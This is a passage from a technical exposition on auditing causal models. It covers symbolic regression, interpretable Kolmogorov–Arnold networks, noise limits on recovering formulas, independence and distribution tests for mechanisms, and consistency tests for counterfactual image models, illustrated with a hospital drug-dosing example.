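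On three of the ten formulas, the standard procedure had a lower median error than the in-context methods when applied to a KAN whose curves use a different kind of bump. A faster version of the in-context idea, which learns the choice of functions during training, produced no usable result on two formulas at the default settings. Sovrano and colleagues also switched off the standard procedure's preference for simple functions to isolate the effect of context, so a user who leaves it on may see a different gap between the methods. They measured prediction error but judged the consistency of the formulas, which matters most to an auditor, only qualitatively.

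In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) try to prevent unreadable curves from forming. Each connection in their network, S2KAN, starts with a spline and a set of familiar functions. Learned gates switch these terms on or off during training, and a penalty on the number of active terms closes the gates on those that contribute little. If no combination of familiar functions works, the spline can stay.

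Symbolic fidelity is the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can match within a set tolerance. A KAN trained on data from sin(x)/x made accurate predictions, but no short formula matched any of its curves, so its symbolic fidelity was 0%. S2KAN reached 100% on the same problem.

Their test on the strength of concrete is closer to an audit. The data cover 1,030 samples with known ingredients and ages.

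| Measure (median) | KAN | S2KAN |
|---|---|---|
| Active curves | 448 | 61 |
| Curves matched within 1% by at most two terms | 2.6% | 85.4% |
| Typical error in strength, megapascals | 4.90 | 5.27 |
| Recipes for which predicted strength falls by more than 1 megapascal with age | 63.5% | 8.8% |

Concrete normally gains strength as it cures, so the predictions counted in the last row are implausible. The KAN was slightly more accurate on test data, but its predictions were implausible for most recipes. An auditor who compared only the test errors would have chosen the network that describes concrete's behavior less well. Bagrow and Bongard caution that the two networks also differ in their training objectives, so the improvement may not come from the familiar functions alone.

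Even S2KAN's formulas need careful reading. In one trained network, the main contribution of age adds two wave-shaped terms to a linear function of the logarithm of age. The sum rises and gradually levels off over the recorded ages, as it should. But the wave-shaped terms don't reflect how concrete cures, and they could bend the curve downwards for concrete older than any in the data.

High symbolic fidelity doesn't imply a correct model. Without a hidden layer, neither the KAN nor S2KAN could fit any of the data from $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$, because the effect of $x$ depends entirely on $y$. S2KAN switched off every curve that mattered, which gave it a fidelity of 100% by convention. With three hidden units, both networks fitted the data almost perfectly. S2KAN, the more readable network, was somewhat less reliable overall. It achieved a very small error in 23 of 30 combinations of test function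 and network shape, compared with 29 for the KAN.

Faroughi and colleagues go further and remove the spline. Each unit in their Symbolic-KAN forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies one function from a library. Training starts with a mixture of the candidate functions and gradually narrows it to one. For data from $x^2$, the final network passed $x$ through one layer unchanged and squared it in the next, and its predictions stayed accurate well beyond the range of the training data.

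A harder example shows how little the chosen functions may reveal. The task was to recover $\sin^3(6x)$ from 100 measurements and a differential equation that the function satisfies. A trigonometric identity turns this into a sum of just two sine waves:

$$\sin^3(6x) = \tfrac34 \sin(6x) - \tfrac14 \sin(18x)$$

Each trained network had 24 units in four layers. With data from −2 to 2, 13 units used a sine or cosine, and the first layer consisted mostly of squares and exponentials. With data from −4 to 4, 21 units used a sine or cosine. Faroughi and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the network was finding the right kind of function. Both networks were accurate, with errors of about 0.06% and 0.9%, but they represent the same function in very different terms, and neither resembles the two-term formula. An auditor who saw only the lists of functions might think the networks represented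 two different laws.

Comparing predictions is safer than comparing formulas. An auditor of the ischaemia mechanism could train it from ten seeds, extract a formula from each run, and plot all ten curves of predicted risk against age on one chart. If the curves agree for most patients but only some turn upwards for the youngest, the upturn comes from the choice of formula, and the predictions for those patients are unreliable.

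## Searching for a formula with symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula directly, whereas a Kolmogorov–Arnold network becomes one only at the end, when a program replaces its trained curves. The user supplies data and a list of permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication, exponentials and sines, and a program searches for a short combination that fits the data well. The formula doesn't have to be a sum of separate effects from each parent, so in principle it can include the drug's harm to older patients.

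### Trees, lengths and scores

Programs store a formula as an expression tree. Operations sit where branches meet, and variables and numbers sit at the ends, or leaves. The split mechanism is

response = 10 + 2 × dose − old × (2 + 3 × dose)

where *old* is 1 for patients of 65 or over and 0 for the rest. Its tree has seven leaves and six operations, or 13 nodes. A formula without the interaction, a + b × old + c × dose, has nine.

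A longer formula can nearly always fit the data better, so the program has to charge for length. A typical score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of nodes})$$

where lower is better and λ is the price of a node. In the hospital's records, dropping the interaction raises the average squared error by 0.30 and saves four nodes. Any price above 0.30/4, or about 0.075, therefore selects a formula that recommends the drug to everyone. Some programs avoid setting a single price by returning the best formula of each length. An auditor should ask for that whole list, because the harm may first appear in a formula slightly longer than the one the builder chose.

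The list of operations matters too. If the records give ages in years instead of two groups, the formula needs a jump at 65, but the usual lists contain no operation that produces one. The program can build a steep S-shaped curve from an exponential, but this takes extra nodes and only approximates the jump.

### How programs search

With four operations and a choice of age, dose or a number at each leaf, there are about 1.2 billion possible formula trees with seven leaves, many of them equivalent. A known causal graph helps by limiting the inputs to the parents. With ten recorded variables instead of two, there would be about 10 trillion trees. Even with few inputs the problem is NP-hard (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025, *Call for Action*), so programs rely on shortcuts for anything but very short formulas.

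Genetic programming, the most common approach, randomly alters a population of formulas, swaps branches between them and keeps those with the best scores. PySR, a widely used example, repeatedly evolves formulas, simplifies them and tunes their constants.

Bayesian search works with probabilities. Before it sees any data, it assigns each formula $f$ a prior probability $p(f)$, which is lower for formulas with more operations. It then scores a formula by its description length, roughly the amount of information needed to record both the formula and its errors:

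$$H(f) = \frac{T}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) + \frac{T}{2} + \frac{k+1}{2}\ln T - \ln p(f)$$

Here $T$ is the number of records, $s^2$ is the average squared error and $k$ is the number of constants in the formula. At each step, the program proposes a small change to its current formula, such as a different operation or an extra term. It accepts any change that shortens the description and sometimes accepts one that lengthens it. A change that increases the description length by 2 has roughly a 14% chance of being accepted. After many steps, the share of time the program has spent on a formula approximates that formula's probability given the data.

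The output is therefore a sample of plausible formulas instead of a single best one. This would have helped with the cardiac ischaemia formula, in which predicted risk turns upwards for the youngest patients. An auditor could count how many sampled formulas contain that upturn.

Gradient-based search, as in Symbolic-KAN and S2KAN, learns which operations to use along with the constants. Each candidate operation gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that training eventually pushes to 0 (the operation is dropped) or 1 (it is kept).

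Other programs draw on knowledge from earlier formulas. Some use a transformer trained on millions of examples to translate a table of data straight into a formula. This is fast, but Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) found in *ERBench* that three such transformers often failed to recover even $x^2$ when the data came from a different range than the training examples. Others ask a language model such as Llama to propose formulas, then fit the constants numerically and give the model the results so it can revise the formulas.

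### How often programs find the true formula

Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested five symbolic regression programs at their default settings on 1,000 secret formulas. They counted a formula as recovered even if it was off by a constant amount or a constant factor. PySR recovered 29%, a simpler genetic program called gplearn recovered 5%, and the other three recovered practically none. On a set of known physics equations, PySR found nearly all those with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13, while the split mechanism has six operations.

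A close fit can hide a failure. Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 methods 30 times each on 24 datasets, including measurements behind famous scientific laws. Only one method recovered one of those laws. For Kepler's law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, the closest formula any method found was

$$1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78$$

The formula fits the data for six planets almost perfectly. But its hyperbolic tangent levels off, so it implies that all planets beyond a certain distance have years of about the same length, whereas in Kepler's law the year keeps lengthening with distance.

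*SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on 50 tasks with known formulas, allowing three hours per run. The table shows six of the methods, with all scores out of 100. The formula score gives full marks for an equivalent formula and up to half marks for a similar one, so it is not the percentage of formulas recovered. A formula that differed from the true one only by an added 0.00000001 did not count as equivalent. Repeatability measures whether different random seeds give valid and similar results.

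| Method | Type | Numerical fit | Formula score | Formula score, 1% noise | Repeatability, 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | Tree search | 77.9 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 12.8 |
| PySR | Genetic | 70.3 | 44.6 | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| FePySR | Genetic, with added features | 59.8 | 48.1 | 35.8 | 43.8 |
| DSO | Reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 32.3 |
| LLM-SR | Language model | 42.6 | 35.9 | 30.9 | 8.2 |
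| DrSR | Language model | 41.9 | 39.5 | 34.7 | 11.7 |

The method with the best numerical fit did not have the best formula score. Noise equal to 1% of the outcome's standard deviation cut PySR's formula score by a third and its repeatability from 31 to 6. Medical data are far noisier. If the noise in the drug scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, it is about 31% of the spread due to age and dose.

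The two language-model methods did not stand out, but both used Llama, which is well behind the best current models. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve such methods by changing what guides the search. The researchers point out that how well a formula fits can be a poor guide to whether its form is right. Near zero, $x - x^3/6$ closely approximates $\sin x$ although it has a different form, while $\exp(1.05x)$ has the same form as $\exp(x)$ but can be far off for large $x$. They therefore trained a second network to estimate how closely a candidate's structure matches the unknown true formula. Half of the search rounds start from the candidate with the best fit, and half from the one with the best estimated structure. They report better fit and structure than earlier language-model methods on 240 equations from a benchmark designed to prevent language models from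 relying on memorised formulas.

Their measure of structure ignores the values of constants, which is reasonable for a search because a program can tune the constants afterwards. But 10 + 2 × dose and 8 − dose then count as the same structure, even though one formula describes a helpful drug and the other a harmful one. An auditor can't rely on a structural score or a numerical score alone.

### The noise limit

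*Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2022) showed that above a certain noise level the true formula is no longer the most plausible one, so even a perfect search would return a different formula.

Their argument compares the true formula with a trivial one that predicts the same constant for every record. The constant fits worse but costs less to describe. The two descriptions have the same length when

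$$\frac{T}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{\langle\delta^2\rangle}{\sigma^2}\right) = \Delta + \frac{k-1}{2}\ln T$$

The left side is the advantage of the true formula in fit, and the right side is its extra cost. When there are many records, this gives a simple approximation for the noise level at which the constant takes over:

$$\sigma^\times \approx \left[\frac{\langle\delta^2\rangle\,T}{2\Delta + (k-1)\ln T}\right]^{1/2}$$

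The symbols mean the following.

- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\sigma^\times$ is its value at the limit.
- $\langle\delta^2\rangle$ is the signal variance, which measures how much the true function varies over the observed range of inputs.
- $T$ is the number of records.
- $k$ is the number of constants in the true formula.
- $\Delta$ is the logarithm of how many times more plausible the trivial formula was before anyone saw the data.

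Take a signal variance of 1, three constants and Δ = 20, which makes the constant about 500 million times more plausible at the outset. For 100 records the limit is √(100/49.2), or about 1.4. For 1,000 records it is √(1000/53.8), or about 4.3. At the first limit the true formula accounts for about a third of the variance in the outcomes, and at the second for only about 5%. (Without the approximation, the limits are 1.25 and 4.25.)

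The limit is an upper bound, because a third formula may overtake the true one at a lower noise level. In simulations with 100 records, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that other formulas began to overtake the true one on some datasets at a noise level of about 0.6, and did so on almost all datasets above 2.

For an auditor, a competing formula that leaves out one important term is usually more dangerous than one that is just a constant. The same calculation applies to the drug if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the prior adds 10 units of description length for the extra operations in the interaction.

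| Patients | Gain in fit from including the interaction | Cost of including it | More plausible formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 12.0 | Without the interaction |
| 100 | 13.2 | 12.3 | With it, narrowly |
| 1,000 | 132 | 13.5 | With it |

With 50 patients, the most plausible formula is on average one that recommends the drug to everybody. It would also predict fairly well. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that far above the limit, the wrong formula's predictions are about as accurate as the noise allows. Good predictions there are therefore no evidence that the formula is correct.

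The calculation assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that the true formula is in the search space. If no short formula describes how patients respond, there is no true formula to recover. The limit also depends on the prior, so "unlearnable" means unlearnable from these data without prior reason to expect this kind of formula. If pharmacologists already had such a reason, so that Δ was 5 instead of 20, the limit for 100 records would rise from 1.4 to about 2.3.

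### Bayesian search in causal models

Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026), in *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, used Bayesian search to find both the parents of a variable and its formula. They score each candidate parent by the share of sampled formulas that contain it. One test used 2,000 observations of two quantities that change over time:

$$x_t = 3.4\,x_{t-1}(1-x_{t-1}^2)\,e^{-x_{t-1}^2} + \varepsilon^x_t$$

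$$y_t = 3.4\,y_{t-1}(1-y_{t-1}^2)\,e^{-y_{t-1}^2} + 0.5\,x_{t-1}y_{t-1} + \varepsilon^y_t$$

The method had to discover that $x$ influences $y$ but not the reverse, and recover the formula for how each quantity depends on its own past.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Parents | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Correct | Close fit within the observed range, but the wrong form |
| 0.4 | Correct | Exact form recovered |
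| 4 | Correct | Not recovered; noise above the limit |
| 10 | Correct | Not recovered; noise above the limit |

The search fails at the lowest noise level because this system relies on noise to move $x$ and $y$ to new values. With very little noise, they stay within a narrow range where several formulas look alike. Somewhat more noise shows how the curve behaves outside that range. The hospital would get the same benefit from a trial with more varied doses, but not from noisier recovery scores, because these do not make doctors prescribe a wider range of doses.

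It is less surprising that symbolic regression finds the correct parents at high noise, because a formula can have the wrong shape and still contain the right variables, as the drug formula without the interaction does. The right variables help someone who is looking for the graph, but an auditor who already has the graph needs the formula's shape, which symbolic regression fails to recover at high noise.

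A harder test shows what can go wrong without a known graph. Guimerà and colleagues simulated an ecosystem in which sunlight warms the air, both affect plant growth, and temperature and growth affect respiration, the carbon dioxide that the ecosystem gives off. For respiration, the method recovered the true equation almost exactly:

| | Equation for respiration |
|---|---|
| True | 0.3 × previous respiration + 0.9 × growth × 0.8^(0.12 × (temperature − 15)) |
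| Recovered | 0.32 × previous respiration + 1.3 × growth × 0.97^temperature |

The last term is nearly the same function in both formulas, even though they look different, because 0.8 to the power 0.12 is about 0.97 and the 15-degree shift turns 0.9 into about 1.3.

The equation for air temperature wrongly left out sunlight, the true cause, and used plant growth and respiration, which are effects of temperature. It still predicted temperature more accurately than the true equation, because effects carry information about their causes. Anyone who used it to simulate an intervention would conclude that cutting down plants changes the air temperature, which is false in this system. A search limited to the true parents could not have made this mistake. A test of the residuals flagged the equations for temperature and growth, both of which included wrong parents, and passed the one for respiration.

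The method ranked first on 13 of 21 combinations of dataset and measure when compared with specialised methods on a standard set of causal discovery problems. It needs more computation as the number of candidate parents grows, and the current version comfortably handles about ten variables.

### Fitting the records or fitting a network

A program can also search for a formula that matches a trained network's outputs instead of the recorded outcomes, a method called distillation. Replacing a KAN's curves with formulas is one form of distillation, and Asanuma cites earlier work that extracted formulas from trained graph neural networks. If the hospital will keep using the network, the auditor needs a formula that describes what the network does, including its mistakes. A formula meant to replace the network has to match the patients' recorded outcomes instead.

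A formula fitted to the records inherits their noise and their gaps. One fitted to a network inherits the network's errors, and adds its own:

$$\hat f - f^* = (\hat f - m) + (m - f^*)$$

Here $f^*$ is the true function, $m$ is the network and $\hat f$ is the formula. Distillation makes the first bracket small but doesn't change the second. If the network has learned the uniform mechanism when the split mechanism is true, a perfect distillation returns the uniform mechanism.

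The auditor can generate any number of noise-free outputs from the network, which makes the search easier but also misleading. Suppose an extra term reproduces an accidental wiggle in the network and cuts the formula's average squared error by 1%. With 1,000 records, the term shortens the description of the data by about 5 units, which may be less than the length it adds to the formula. With a million network outputs, it shortens the description of the data by about 5,000 units, so the search will include it. But the million outputs contain no more information about patients than the records used to train the network, and the noise limit for those records still applies.

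Networks also make errors when the data are clean. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues trained small networks on data from known formulas and found that below a certain noise level the networks' predictions stopped improving, because the networks could not interpolate accurately between data points. The formulas found by Bayesian search kept improving. When a short formula exists and the noise is low, searching for it directly in the records is therefore likely to work better than deriving it from a trained network.

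An auditor of a distilled formula should ask for its errors against both the network and held-out records. The queries should stay within combinations of parent values that occur in the records.

### EML-CD

EML-CD, Asanuma's method, learns the graph and the formulas together by gradient-based search. It builds every formula from a single operation:

$$\mathrm{eml}(x, y) = e^x - \ln y$$

Nesting this operation and the number 1 can produce any elementary function. The exponential is simply eml(x, 1). The logarithm takes three nested steps:

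$$\ln x = \mathrm{eml}\big(1,\ \mathrm{eml}(\mathrm{eml}(1, x),\ 1)\big)$$

In practice EML-CD uses trees only two or three levels deep, with a linear function of the parent at each leaf. Each node has a gate that, when shut, skips the operation and passes one input through unchanged. If all the gates on the path to a leaf are shut, the formula is a straight line. Training opens or shuts the gates gradually. In one example, forcing them open or shut only at the end turned a formula that explained 67% of the variance into one that predicted worse than a constant.

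The method first fits a tree to every pair of variables. It then adds arrows to the graph, starting with the best-fitting pairs and skipping any arrow that would create a loop.

Asanuma tested how well the trees recover known functions in isolation, with one parent, little noise and 2,000 observations. For 10 of 11 function families, including exponentials, square roots and S-shaped curves, the recovered curve had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the true one. The exception was a rapidly oscillating sine. Curves with similar shapes can correlate highly even when their formulas differ.

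EML-CD's results were weaker when it also had to find the graph. On simulated systems of ten variables, the average squared error of its learned functions on held-out data was 3.67, compared with 7,644 for a method that picks from a fixed dictionary of five functions. This gap overstates EML-CD's advantage, because nearly all of the 7,644 comes from one of the three random seeds, on which the dictionary method chose a function that extrapolated very badly, with an error of about 23,000. EML-CD had no failure of that size, but it captured strong curves only partially and did not reliably recover cosines. The two methods made about the same number of mistakes in the graph.

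Given measurements of 11 proteins, EML-CD found about 6 of the 17 known connections between them. About three quarters of the connections it reported were correct, the highest share among the nine methods compared. Different random seeds can give different formulas for the same connection, so a formula from a single run is weak evidence about the mechanism.

EML-CD's formulas can also misstate causal effects. The method adds up one-parent effects, so it cannot represent the split mechanism. It fits each tree to a single pair and does not refit it to adjust for other parents, so under the uniform mechanism its formula for dose and response would show the observational gain of 2.2 points from the second unit instead of the true 1.1. An auditor who read that formula as the effect of an intervention would be wrong even if the graph were correct.

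### Whether nested formulas are readable

Some of EML-CD's equations are easy to read. For two of the proteins, Erk and Akt, the gates shut and left Akt = 1.22 × Erk. For Raf and Mek, the equation written out in full is

$$\text{Mek} = 1.41\Big[e^{0.35R - 0.50} - \ln\big(e^{0.45 - 0.21R} - \ln(0.27 - 0.05R)\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the level of Raf, and both proteins are in standard deviations from their averages. Few biologists could tell from this whether more Raf means more Mek. Asanuma answers that by computing the slope, which is between 0.37 and 0.78 and so always positive. But an auditor can compute slopes for a neural network as well.

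The printed equation also differs slightly from what the program calculates. To prevent numerical failures, the software replaces any logarithm input below 0.5 with 0.5. The innermost input, $0.27 - 0.05R$, is below 0.5 unless Raf is at least 4.6 standard deviations below average, so the replacement applies to practically all the data. That logarithm is therefore a constant, −0.69, and Raf has no influence through it. With the replacement, the slope runs from 0.38 to 0.78 as $R$ goes from −2 to 2, in line with the published range. The equation as printed gives slopes from 0.30 to 0.56.

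Over the same range, a much simpler formula agrees with the program's actual output to within about 0.02:

$$\text{Mek} \approx -0.30 + 0.53R + 0.05R^2$$

A biologist can see from this that Mek rises by about half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of Raf, and slightly faster when Raf is high. The simpler formula should be printed with the range of Raf values it applies to, because below a Raf value of −5.3 the parabola slopes the other way, and more Raf would appear to reduce Mek.

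## Testing a mechanism without relying on its formula

An auditor can also test a mechanism without reading it, by comparing its output with the records or with an experiment. These tests work equally well on a formula, a network or a chain of diffusion steps. They can show that a mechanism is wrong but not that it is right, so the auditor has to know which mistakes each test would miss.

### Whether the recovered noise depends on the parents

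Causal sufficiency implies that a variable's noise is independent of the variable's parents. If an auditor recovers every patient's noise and finds that it varies with age or dose, the mechanism, the assumption of additive noise, or the graph is wrong.

Take the additive model with a dose slope of 1.1 that the analyst fitted when the split mechanism was true. Its residual still contains 0.9 times the dose in younger patients and −2.1 times the dose in older ones. On average, the residuals are:

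| | 1 unit | 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | −0.72 (14% of patients) | +0.18 (56%) |
| 65 or over | +0.42 (24%) | −1.68 (6%) |

The residuals average zero at each dose and in each age group, so averaging them by one parent at a time hides the mistake. It is obvious only when age and dose are considered together.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) tests all the parents together, so nobody has to guess which combination matters. For every pair of patients $i$ and $j$, it takes a measure $K_{ij}$ of how similar their parent values are and a measure $L_{ij}$ of how similar their residuals are:

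$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}$$

The tildes mean that row and column averages have been subtracted. The sum is large if patients of similar age and dose also tend to have similar residuals. To judge whether the sum is larger than chance would explain, the auditor can shuffle the residuals among the patients many times and recalculate it each time. Almodóvar and colleagues recommend HSIC for testing each mechanism, and a version called dHSIC for testing whether all the noise terms are independent of one another.

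A hidden common cause can escape this test. Suppose that frailty $F$, a dose disturbance $e$ and the noise $u$ all follow standard bell curves, and that nobody records frailty:

$$\text{dose} = F + e, \qquad \text{response} = \text{dose} - 2F + u$$

Both variables are measured from their averages. Each unit of dose raises the response by 1. But substituting the first equation into the second gives a response of $e - F + u$, which is uncorrelated with the dose. A regression therefore estimates that the drug has no effect, and its residuals are independent of the dose because uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are independent. Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2023), in *Assessing the overall and partial causal well-specification of nonlinear additive noise models*, give jointly normal data as the prime example of this failure. They consider the test a useful guide for most other distributions.

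The test also makes ordinary statistical errors. In simulations with 100 records, a single test accepted about 56% of the wrong models, and combining the results of many random splits of the data reduced this to about a third. The test also rejected correct models too often, because an imperfect regression leaves the residuals dependent on the parents. Schultheiss and Bühlmann argue that a user should distrust the fitted function in that case anyway.

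For a normalizing flow, testing whether the recovered noise is independent of age and dose adds little to checking the fit. If the flow reproduces the distribution of scores at every age and dose, the noise will be independent of both, even if the flow's counterfactuals are wrong.

### Whether generated records look real

The auditor can also have the model generate artificial patients and compare them with real ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with average similarities:

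$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(\hat x,\hat x')] - 2\,E[k(x,\hat x)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are real records, $\hat x$ and $\hat x'$ are generated ones, and $k$ falls from 1 towards 0 as two records move apart. With a suitable $k$, the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The other common method is to train a classifier to spot the generated records, as in KaCGM's benchmarks, where a score of 0.5 meant the classifier did no better than chance.

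A model can make a harmful mistake even when the classifier's accuracy is low. Suppose the additive drug model generates patients with the right ages and doses, and draws its noise from a bell curve with the standard deviation of the residuals, 1.14. The model recommends the drug to everyone, yet even the best possible classifier would label only about 58% of the records correctly. Among older patients on 2 units, it would label 78% correctly. Running the classifier within groups as well as on the whole table is therefore worthwhile.

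Even a perfect match does not answer the causal questions. The regression shows no effect of dose because of frailty, yet it reproduces the joint distribution of dose and response exactly. The two coin-toss models also match each other exactly, even though they give different answers about individuals.

Almodóvar and colleagues ran a sensitivity experiment to see whether these diagnostics detect noise that is not additive. They generated 6,000 samples from a system of three variables, kept half for validation, and repeated this ten times. The third variable was

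$$x_3 = 0.4x_1 + 0.1x_1^2 + 0.7x_2 - \tfrac12 x_2^2 + \tfrac18 x_2^3 - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,x_2\tanh(u_3+1) + \tfrac12 u_3$$

When α is 0, the noise is additive, as their model KaCGM assumes. As α rises towards 1, the effect of $x_2$ depends more on the noise. At higher α, KaCGM's generated data matched the real data less well, and the noise it recovered became dependent on the parents. A causal normalizing flow continued to match the data well, and its recovered noise stayed independent. Almodóvar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a more flexible model alongside KaCGM and rejecting KaCGM if the flexible model does clearly better. This check requires no experiment.

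The flow's counterfactuals can be wrong even when it passes both tests. With α = 1 and $x_2$ above 1 (roughly one case in eight), $x_3$ falls as the noise increases near −1 and rises as it increases elsewhere. A flow's output always moves in one direction as the noise increases, so it cannot represent this mechanism.

On the cardiovascular data, Almodóvar and colleagues calculated HSIC only for continuous variables. Ischaemia is a yes-or-no variable, so its noise can't be recovered, and the published formula for it was never tested for independence.

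### Which effects survive when the model fails

A model that fails the independence test may still be right about some of its parents. Suppose older patients' scores vary more than younger patients' scores, but the dose does not change the spread:

$$\text{response} = m(\text{age}, \text{dose}) + s(\text{age})\,u$$

An additive noise model fails here because the size of the residuals depends on age. Among patients of the same age, however, the residuals do not depend on dose. Changing a patient's dose therefore shifts their score by exactly the change in $m$, and the model's counterfactuals about dose are correct, though not those about age.

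Schultheiss and Bühlmann call this partial well-specification. The effect of a parent survives under two conditions:

- Once the other recorded variables are known, the parent carries no information about the hidden causes of the outcome.
- The parent does not interact with those hidden causes. For a parent $X$ and a hidden cause $H$, the outcome $\sin(X) + \sin(H)$ meets this condition and $\sin(X + H)$ does not.

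Together they imply something testable, which is that the residual is independent of the parent among cases with the same values of all the other variables. They also imply that a regression gives the right counterfactual when only this parent changes from $x$ to $x'$ and the others stay at $r$:

$$y' = y + E[Y \mid x', r] - E[Y \mid x, r]$$

The formula applies only if the combination of $x'$ and $r$ occurs in the data.

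This kind of conditional independence is hard to test directly. Schultheiss and Bühlmann instead use the FOCI algorithm, which selects the variables that help to predict the residuals. They randomly split the data in half 25 times. Each time, they fit the regression on one half and examine the residuals in the other, then swap the halves. If the model as a whole fails the HSIC test, they still keep the effects of those variables that FOCI selects much less often than the others.

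The significance level for this last comparison has no exact meaning, although a stricter level leads to fewer false approvals. Noise that takes only a few values can also mislead the algorithm, however many records there are, because a tiny error in a fitted slope then orders the residuals at each noise level exactly by the parent's value, which looks like dependence. Bell-shaped data with a hidden common cause can pass the partial test, just as they pass the full one.

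### How far equally good models can disagree

None of these tests measures how wrong a counterfactual could be. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman estimate this with their three-step search for a rival model.

1. Train a model in the usual way.
2. Train a second model of the same design to minimise $L_{\text{fit}} + (D - \tau)^2$. Here $D$ is the average squared difference between the two models' counterfactuals, and $\tau$ is a target for it.
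3. Repeat with higher targets until the second model fits the data noticeably worse. The largest disagreement before that point is the estimated worst-case error.

They divide $D$ by the average squared change that the first model predicts. A value of 1 means that the disagreement between the models is as large as the intervention's predicted effect on the outcome.

The first test used the mechanism by which stroke thickness affects a digit's brightness. Its counterfactuals are identifiable because brightness always rises with a single noise term. The second flow's fit began to worsen as soon as training encouraged it to disagree at all with the first, as it should when counterfactuals are identifiable.

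The other test used a randomly initialised network with two noise terms and a two-dimensional outcome, a case where theory predicts that the data do not determine the counterfactuals. A second generative adversarial network fit the data well until its disagreement with the first over the counterfactuals reached about 1. The first network's counterfactuals could therefore be as far from the truth as they are from the original outcomes.

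The search covers only models of the chosen design. Two flows would both predict that the 70-year-old who scored 9 on 1 unit would also have scored 9 on 2 units, so the estimated error would be close to zero, although the mirror-image mechanism predicts a score of 3. The search can find this 6-point gap only if the auditor allows mechanisms that reverse the noise. Training may also fail to find the model whose predictions differ most, so a small estimated error is weaker evidence than a large one.

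### Consistency tests for images

A true counterfactual image is rarely available, since nobody can photograph the same person at two ages on the same day. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns three properties that hold in every causal model into tests. Let $f(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa}^*)$ be the image that a model returns when the parents of image $x$ change from $\mathrm{pa}$ to $\mathrm{pa}^*$.

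- Composition: an intervention that changes nothing should return the original, so $f(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa}) = x$. The score is the distance between the two images after one or more passes.
- Reversibility: changing a parent and then changing it back should also return the original. This holds only if the mechanism is invertible.
- Effectiveness: the new image should show the requested parent values. A separate network, trained to estimate those values from images, checks this.

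A useless model can do well on some of these. In a test on coloured handwritten digits, Monteiro and colleagues included a function that always returns the original image. It scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but showed the requested digit only 10.5% of the time. A variational autoencoder that generated a new image without using the original showed the right digit 97% of the time, but lost the original's other features.

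Real models have to trade these properties off. Monteiro and colleagues modelled faces using an autoencoder with 42 layers of latent codes. Inferring all 42 from the original image gave a composition distance of 3.7 and an effectiveness score of 0.85 for smiling, where 1 is perfect. Inferring only 8 raised effectiveness to 0.93 but worsened the composition distance to 20.9. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore argues that the tests can't establish which model is best unless one model scores best on all three properties.

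The network that checks effectiveness can be wrong too. When colour and digit were strongly related in its training data, its accuracy at recognising digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling the data to break that relation raised it to 96.7%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of model on digits, faces and brain scans. The hierarchical autoencoder, which has several layers of latent codes, did best on most measures. On brain scans its composition distance was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.27 for an adversarial network. For interventions on the volume of the ventricles, its error was 0.04, while the other two models had errors of 0.20 and 0.22. The benchmark left out reversibility because its interventions could not always be undone.

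For three-dimensional scans, *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) also found that the hierarchical autoencoder preserved the original scan best. But for four of the brain regions, every model's volume errors were larger when the intervention should have left the region alone than when it targeted the region.

Newer image models complicate the tests. Many diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the requested attributes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits the composition test because it is ill-defined for models that use this guidance. The tests are still standard practice, according to *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026).

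The latest results come from *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of editing a brain scan with the same trained network. Inversion runs the network backwards and then forwards, as diffusion mechanisms do, while the inversion-free method moves the image directly. The requested edit was to enlarge the ventricles to the 95th percentile. Distances are on a perceptual scale where 0 means identical.

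| Measure | Inversion | Inversion-free |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change delivered | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Distance from the original before any intervention | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Distance after making the change and undoing it | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable outputs | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

A doctor who used the images made without inversion to judge how a disease might progress would see less than half of the requested change. With inversion, the change is closer to the request, but other anatomy may also have changed.

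Vishnubhatla and colleagues also prove that any two methods that deliver exactly the requested attributes have the same effectiveness, however different their images are. They found a failure that did not show up in any of their scores. For many requests, a model they trained from scratch on faces produced similar outputs regardless of whose face it was given. Each output had the right attribute and was a normal distance from its original. An auditor could catch this by comparing different people's counterfactuals.

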